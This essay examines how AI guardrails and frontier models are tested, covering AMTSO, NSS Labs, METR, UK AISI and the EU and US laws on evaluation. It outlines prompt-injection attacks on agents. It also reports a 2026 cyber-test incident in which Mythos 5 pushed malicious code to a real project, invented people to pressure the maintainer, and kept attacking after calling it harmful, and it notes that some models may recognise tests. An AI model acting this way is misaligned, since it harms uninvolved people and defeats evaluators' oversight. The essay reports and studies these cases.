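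An agent may read a web page, search a database and send an email during one task. An attacker can hide an instruction on the web page telling the agent to email the database to a stranger. A product could stop this by removing the instruction, refusing the database search or blocking the email. AMTSO wants testers to credit any of these, as long as the harm does not occur. An alert that arrives after the data has left does not count as prevention.

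A tester who checked only whether a product spotted the hidden instruction would mark down one that missed it but reliably blocked the email. Antivirus testers stopped scanning folders of stored files and started trying to infect a working computer for the same reason.

#### Does the attack work without the product?

AMTSO would normally accept a test case only if the attack succeeds when the security product is absent or switched off. The harmless tasks in the test also have to work without the product. Otherwise, a tester might blame the product for blocking a task that the agent could never have completed.

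An attack on an agent can stop working because the server meant to receive the stolen data has gone offline, or because an update has made the model resistant to it. In the draft, AMTSO compares such attacks to inactive malware. The half-disinfected files in Bontchev's virus collection caused a similar problem for antivirus testers. Testers may simulate the attacker's server in the laboratory, much as antivirus testers used a simulated internet. AMTSO advises checking the attacks before and after the test, since the model can change during the test.

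#### Who stopped the attack, the product or the model?

AI models refuse many harmful requests without any help. AMTSO asks testers to report these refusals but not to credit them to the security product unless it demonstrably caused them. The draft distinguishes six outcomes:

| What happened | How the tester counts it |
|---|---|
| The product stopped or seriously disrupted the attack | Prevented |
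| The product flagged the attack, but the harm still occurred | Detected but not prevented |
| The model refused on its own | Model refusal, no credit to the product |
| The model remarked that something looked suspicious, but the harm still occurred | Model recognition, no credit to the product |
| The attack succeeded and the product did not react | Missed |
| The tester cannot tell | Inconclusive |

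Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to an agent whose model always refuses 60 of them. Guardrail A blocks 20 of the other 40 attacks, and guardrail B blocks 30. If the tester counts every attack that fails, A scores 80%, B scores 90%, and a guardrail that does nothing scores 60%. If the tester counts only the 40 attacks that work without a guardrail, A scores 50%, B scores 75%, and the guardrail that does nothing scores zero. Counting the model's refusals raises every product's score and narrows the gap between A and B from 25 points to 10.

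SecureIQLab's plan doesn't mention running the attacks without the guardrail first. This matters because the plan gives 75% credit for blocking an attack without logging it. When the model itself refuses a request, the attack fails and the guardrail logs nothing, so a tester could mistake the refusal for a silent block. If the model refused 60 of 100 attacks and the tester made this mistake every time, a guardrail that did nothing would score 60 × 0.75 = 45%. The laboratory could avoid the mistake by checking whether each request reached the model, and it may well do so.

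Antivirus testers have long had to separate a product from the protection around it. Web browsers, for example, warn users about phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. When AV-Comparatives tests a security product, it switches off the browser's own protection where possible, according to its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*. A tester usually can't switch off an AI model's own refusals, because the tendency to refuse comes largely from its training. AMTSO therefore has testers record refusals separately.

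#### How many attacks may a vendor supply?

Participating vendors may contribute attacks, but AMTSO advises testers not to give "disproportionate weighting" to any one vendor's attacks. Cylance's 48 samples are an extreme example of what this advice is meant to prevent. AMTSO also advises testers to report, where feasible, how many attacks came from vendors, from published research and from the tester.

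AMTSO sets no limit on the share of a test's attacks that one vendor can supply. A laboratory could take 30% of its attacks from one company and argue that this was proportionate. Disclosure would at least let readers notice, and a careful laboratory could publish the scores with and without that company's attacks. AMTSO also warns testers against choosing cases that suit one vendor's design, which could happen even if no vendor supplied any cases.

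#### What if the result changes from one run to the next?

An AI model may refuse a request once and obey it the next time. If this variation affects the result, AMTSO asks testers to repeat the run and report how often each outcome occurred, along with the margin of error. It lets them choose the number of repetitions.

If an attack succeeds in 30% of attempts without a security product, a tester who tries it once beforehand has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and might discard it as inactive. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 3% (0.7 to the power of 10). A single failure with the product switched on is also weak evidence that the product blocked the attack, because the attack would fail 70% of the time even if the guardrail did nothing.

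Antivirus testers had faced a milder version of this problem with products that relied on cloud protection. The draft leaves the statistical details to testers, as AMTSO's 2008 principles did. Because a later tester may be unable to reproduce a run, AMTSO also asks laboratories to keep detailed logs and recordings so vendors can examine disputed results.

### What the guidelines exclude

The June draft leaves out "model alignment, helpfulness, truthfulness, or jailbreak resistance as a standalone model property". Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jailbreaks can still appear in a test as attacks for a security product to stop, but a laboratory that follows the guidelines measures what the product adds to the model's own resistance.

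The exclusion makes sense for AMTSO, whose members know how to compare a computer with and without a security product. It also means a developer can't use the guidelines to support a claim that its model is safe. A company that buys a well-tested guardrail would still need separate evidence about the model behind it, particularly if staff can also use the model without the guardrail.

AMTSO also excludes attacks on a model's training and attempts to overload the computers it runs on. Products that don't inspect images should not lose marks for failing to catch instructions hidden in them. These limits keep the test fair to vendors, but a report has to state them clearly, because a customer's agent may read images even if the guardrail doesn't.

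The draft calls for separate false-positive figures, so a laboratory can't hide them in an overall score. AMTSO suggests testing with legitimate work that looks risky, such as an analyst exporting many records to an approved destination. It also counts a request for the user's approval as a form of prevention. This favors products that ask constantly, since people may start clicking "yes" without reading. AMTSO tries to address this by asking testers to record such requests and judge whether they give the user enough information to decide.

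All of this is advice. A laboratory can meet AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard and still count the model's refusals in a product's favour.

### NSS Labs keeps its attacks hidden

NSS Labs, which once sued AMTSO over rules that gave vendors advance notice of tests, took a more secretive approach. The methodology that NSS Labs (2026) released on 28 April covers guardrails and similar products, which it calls AI Protection Systems. It has eight dimensions: resistance to prompt injection, prevention of data theft, resilience under stress, accuracy in enforcing a customer's policies, control of agents and their tools, record-keeping, speed, and the ability to work with different AI models. A summary on the laboratory's website lists techniques for evading detection instead of the last item.

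The laboratory plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without giving vendors "full visibility" into them beforehand. A vendor that reads SecureIQLab's plan knows to stop its product from mistaking every 16-digit number for a payment card. Hiding the cases prevents that sort of preparation, but outsiders then have to trust the laboratory to choose realistic cases.

NSS Labs tests each product against the features its vendor has publicly documented and does not intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, and AMTSO also wants tests to reflect what a product claims to do. But two guardrails may then face different tests, and a vendor could avoid a difficult test by documenting fewer features. MITRE's experience suggests that vendors will publish their own rankings if the laboratory doesn't.

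The lead partner is Keysight Technologies, a maker of test equipment. Keysight supports the programme's development and execution, according to an earlier announcement by NSS Labs (2026). It may sell more test tools if companies start testing guardrails more often, which is a different interest from wanting a particular guardrail to win. NSS Labs doesn't disclose in its announcements who pays for the tests.

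NSS Labs does not appear to have published any results from the programme by early December 2026. It has published a test of another kind of product, a Zscaler service that filters employees' internet traffic. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives the exact version and reports that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples. Anyone can download the full report for free, whereas the old company sold its reports.

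Publishing the counts also lets readers check the percentages. The announcement reports that Zscaler blocked 311 of 317 exploits (attacks that use flaws in software), or 99.05%. But 311 of 317 is 98.1%. A count of 314 would give 99.05%, so 311 is probably a misprint.

### F5, Amazon and Microsoft as advisers

Six weeks before releasing the methodology, NSS Labs published two papers on how companies should choose AI security products. NSS Labs (2026) said it had developed them "in collaboration with" AWS, F5 and Microsoft. AWS and F5 both sell guardrails that such a test could cover.

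The argument for involving the three companies is that they see failures outsiders don't. Ian Lauth, a director of product marketing at F5, wrote that they encounter threats and failed deployments that most vendors never see. Parts of the papers support this. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* warns that when a safety check takes too long, an overloaded system may skip it and let the request through. An engineer who has run such a system would probably think to test for this sooner than someone who had only attacked one with prompts.

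The papers also make demands that vendors may dislike. In the second, a buyer's guide, NSS Labs tells customers to negotiate the right to attack the products they buy and to run automated tests on them continuously. It adds that vendors who restrict such testing "signal immaturity". F5, AWS and Microsoft put their names to this advice, which suggests they wanted more than an advertisement.

But companies that help decide what a test covers can favour themselves without changing any scores. The buyer's guide lists seven areas for judging a product: control of inputs, control of outputs, resilience, policies, agents, record-keeping and integration with other systems. Five days later, NSS Labs announced a test with seven dimensions, six of which closely match these areas. The seventh was speed instead of integration, but the version released in April also added a form of integration. It is probably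 easier for large vendors to do well on record-keeping and integration than for a small company whose main strength is detecting attacks.

The overlap doesn't prove that the vendors chose the dimensions. NSS Labs may have brought its own list to the papers, and anyone testing guardrails would include most of these subjects. The first paper's central conclusion, that securing the AI model is not enough and that controls outside the model are "essential", more clearly suits the companies involved. It may be true, but a company selling such controls would want customers to believe it either way. A test could check the claim by measuring how many attacks succeed against the model alone and how many succeed with a guardrail added.

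F5 also used the papers in its own marketing, announcing in a press release that the NSS Labs research "sets the standard for evaluating AI security". Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, wrote that the three companies supported the work. NSS Labs did not disclose in its announcement whether this support included money.

Vendors' advice seems most useful for deciding which kinds of failure to test, and most dangerous when it extends to choosing the attacks. NSS Labs keeps its test cases secret, which should help separate the two decisions, provided that the contributors to the papers know no more about the cases than their competitors do. It also accepted comments on the methodology from any vendor or customer until 15 May, which gave competitors a chance to object. Vendors also contributed to AMTSO's draft, but they wrote it with people from several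 laboratories.

### Money, secrecy and the right to publish

| | SecureIQLab's test | AMTSO's draft | NSS Labs' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The laboratory pays, then sells marketing rights | Leaves the subject to AMTSO's standard, which requires disclosure | Not disclosed in the announcements; Keysight is lead partner |
| Secrecy | Aim of every scenario is public; details on request | Testers describe their cases but may hide dangerous details | Vendors do not see all the cases beforehand |
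| Vendor comment | On settings before the test, and on results for two weeks | Testers keep records for vendors to review | On the methodology, until 15 May |
| Publication | The laboratory decides; vendors have three grounds for opting out | Testers warn vendors of new flaws before publishing | Announcements do not explain whether a vendor can withhold a result |

SecureIQLab explains most clearly who can stop test results from being published. NSS Labs also sells confidential tests to vendors. Keeping its attacks secret would do little good if vendors could choose which guardrail results to publish.

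Even a laboratory that wants to publish needs access to the product. SecureIQLab's schedule allows it to buy products from vendors that don't volunteer. But a vendor can remotely switch off a guardrail that runs on its servers as easily as Falcon was switched off in 2017, and the licence may forbid testing. Customers could follow the buyer's guide and negotiate a contractual right to test, but they would also need permission to share their results.

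## Safety tests that AI developers run on their own models

AMTSO's draft guidelines for AI agent security don't cover the safety of the model itself. The company that built the model does most of the safety testing on it. It decides which abilities would be dangerous, chooses or builds the tests, runs them, interprets the results and publishes them in a system card. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, divides the work into two stages. The developer's own staff first assess what the model can do, then check whether the safeguards around it are strong enough. Outsiders can support both stages where the developer judges it "appropriate".

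### A decision about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could help someone develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Anthropic had discretion at each stage:

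1. *Writing the threshold.* Anthropic sets its own limits in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon, as Anthropic put it in the card for Mythos 5.1. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Anthropic can also revise these limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the policy changes it made by August.
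2. *Choosing the tests.* Testers can't safely try to make a weapon, so they work on something less dangerous. In one exercise, 16 people took on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 took on one involving rare earths. They had 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2.
3. *Running the tests.* The teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. Anthropic could fix these faults and repeat the exercise, or accept the results as they stood. A smoother set-up might have made the model look more dangerous.
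4. *Interpreting the results.* Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's advice. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.
5. *Setting the safeguards.* Anthropic decides how strict the filters should be, and can change them after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut an earlier model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the bans on riskier subjects such as virology.
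6. *Publishing.* Anthropic writes the system card and chooses what to leave out.

The results in the fourth step seem to conflict. By the graders' estimate, the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast, counting 16 hours as two eight-hour working days. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. But a plan that scores 3 out of 10 for feasibility will probably fail in a laboratory. Anthropic gave more weight to the poor plans than to the time saved.

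Anthropic made its CB-2 decision on Opus 5.5 partly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Comparing a model with an earlier one is reasonable for one release, but modest improvements add up. If each model were 20% better than the last, the fourth successor would be about twice as good as the original (1.2 to the power of 4 is 2.07).

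A fixed cut-off would have its own problems, because the graders' scores are opinions and a model could save experts a lot of time on plans that don't work. But Anthropic could announce before a test which combination of results would change its decision. Under AMTSO's standard, antivirus laboratories must similarly publish their scoring rules in the test plan.

### Who else tests the models, and on what terms

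METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting on their own, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release to judge how far the model could automate AI research. METR (2026) discloses the terms of the review at the top of its summary. It worked without pay and had access to an early snapshot of the model over the internet. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which also appears in the system card.

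METR took no fee, so it avoided the problem NSS Labs had when its customers were also the companies it tested. But it needs Anthropic's permission to see the next model. METR also relied partly on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview to conclude that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on certain tasks. It recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release, so they don't cover later changes to the model.

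Four days before the summary came out, METR published a broader assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research, based on far more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had cited the absence of a sustained twofold speed-up as evidence that the model was not yet close to replacing its researchers. METR's estimate does not settle whether the speed-up has passed that level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

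The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. In its cybersecurity tests, it can switch off the developers' filters to measure a model's full capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had similar arrangements since August 2024, when its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

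In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, with some outside safeguards relaxed. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, and that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. The two companies, like the vendors that review each other's MLPerf entries, had the skill and motive to find faults, and each published some findings favorable to its rival.

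| Tester | Model version | Time | Payment | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on Mythos 5.2 | Early snapshot | Observations dated 47 days before release | None | METR, after Anthropic's edits |
| UK AISI | Some pre-release snapshots, sometimes without filters | Set by private agreement | Public funds | AISI for its own reports, the developer for its system card |
| CAISI | Versions from before and after release | Set by private agreement | Public funds | CAISI for its own reports, the developer for its system card |
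| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Early summer 2025 | None announced | Each company for its own findings |

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the case for outside audits, says that auditors typically have only the access any paying customer could buy, and can rarely examine training data or a model's code. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, because someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet. Anthropic then offered METR much more access than auditors typically have, under an agreement for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

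### The cybertesting incident of July 2026

In another incident that month, on 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a system where AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that the institute had run the test 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

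AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The institute acknowledged that it had first allowed internet access when models were weaker and was too slow to reconsider, and that it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Some of its instructions were also wrong, which made the task seem impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was solvable as intended.

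Outside experts disagree about how badly AISI erred. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, agrees about the monitoring but calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the misconduct in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. This agrees with AISI's total of ten, since the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run. Anthropic reviewed all nine transcripts. It had already attributed similar behaviour in its own incidents to two faults, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as "motivated reasoning"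 and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

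After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules, yet it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is too high when a model has been told to leave a stranger alone. Five other models also frequently attacked after stating that it would hurt real people.

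These results make it less likely that an innocent mistake is the full explanation. They also matter for anyone who tests models by interviewing them, because a model that answers a direct question correctly may still do the wrong thing halfway through a difficult job.

Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models attacked much less, but not on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thought better training might have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated run because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust its results.

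The handling of this problem compares well with the dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs, in which buyers waited 27 months for a correction. The tester disclosed the problem within a week, and both sides published detailed analyses within three months. A few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts, and a larger group read redacted ones. The two analyses are not fully independent, since the teams discussed their findings while working on them. AISI is therefore giving the transcripts to METR for a third review, though METR relies on Anthropic for access to Anthropic's models.

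UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would work in.

### Proposals for independent evaluators

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. He and his colleagues argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of a particular system at the first level to continuous checks on a developer at the fourth, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues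 recommend the first level as a starting point for leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels would show readers how closely an auditor had looked, unlike a phrase such as "independently tested". The highest levels are still mostly a subject of research, because nobody yet knows how to rule out deception by a company that controls the computers, the records and the model.

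The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and AVERI, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside tester's access, independence from the developer, and disclosures. Like AMTSO's standard, AEF-1 covers how people conduct a test, so a tester could meet it with an easy test. Critics will find AEF-1 harder to dismiss as a way of protecting the companies under test, because evaluators wrote it, whereas vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO. But evaluators can't make a developer accept their conditions. They can only refuse to work without them, and the developer may then find a less strict evaluator.

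The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) also published a guide to best practice for third-party evaluators in July. The network's ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it decided to concentrate on the science of evaluation.

None of this funds the testing. An article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they test for their fees. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start the fund. The Forum would be a poor choice to distribute the money, however, because developers as a group could still favour lenient evaluators.

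### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested whether paying auditors centrally makes them more honest. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

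They divided 473 factories into two groups at random. The 240 in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent staff measured a random sample of the emissions again, to check the auditor's figures.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

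Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

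This is better evidence than the history of antivirus laboratories, because the two groups of factories differed only by chance. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the 80% is not the effect of random assignment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, since an auditor who invents a figure risks being caught when someone else measures the same chimney.

The Gujarat remedy would work differently for AI safety testing. METR took no fee for testing Mythos 5.2, so paying it from a central fund would not have removed a financial incentive to please the developer. Developers influence evaluators mainly by deciding who gets access, and a regulator that assigned evaluators would take over that decision. However, random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but very few organisations can judge whether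 a model would help someone make a new virus, and not all of them could also test whether it would help with cyberattacks.

Repeat checks would transfer more easily. A second team could catch false or careless reporting by rerunning a random sample of a developer's tests on the same version of the model and comparing the scores. This would help less with the fourth step in Anthropic's decision, because CB-2 has no numerical threshold like the legal limit that Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with.

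### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The Act does not require outside testers, but the accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

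Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could use the first exception many times in a row. The European Commission can check the developer's judgement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

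California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. In its recent system cards, Anthropic judges its models against both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the California law.

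The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a system card more legal weight than an ordinary advertisement. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, whereas the TPC fined Oracle $10,000. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a statement such as "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" was false, because the developer wrote the threshold and it depends on judgement.

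New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither state requires developers to let anyone else test a model before release. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements for access to models.

### What Anthropic and Dario Amodei propose

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic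 conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Licensing could keep out new evaluators and freeze today's tests in place, because the field is small and its methods change quickly. But if developers can hire anyone, they can choose an evaluator who is likely to pass them, much as the factories in Gujarat could with their auditors. The TPC dealt with this by certifying auditors itself, which was possible because its benchmarks had detailed rules that an auditor could learn. The court test is a bigger weakness. An evaluator's report may show that a model is more dangerous than its developer admits without proving that a catastrophe is imminent, and the government would then have no power to act on it.

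Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

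The waiting period could help evaluators as much as it slowed developers. METR had to assess Mythos 5.2 from an early snapshot. A gap of two or three months would give METR time to test the finished model before Anthropic relied on it for research.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that large companies were asking for rules that would suit them. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already employs people to write risk reports and host outside testers, while a smaller competitor would have to start from nothing. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models, as California does with its revenue and computing thresholds. But Anthropic would also lose some freedom under the plan, including the power to decide by itself when a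 model is safe enough to train its successor.
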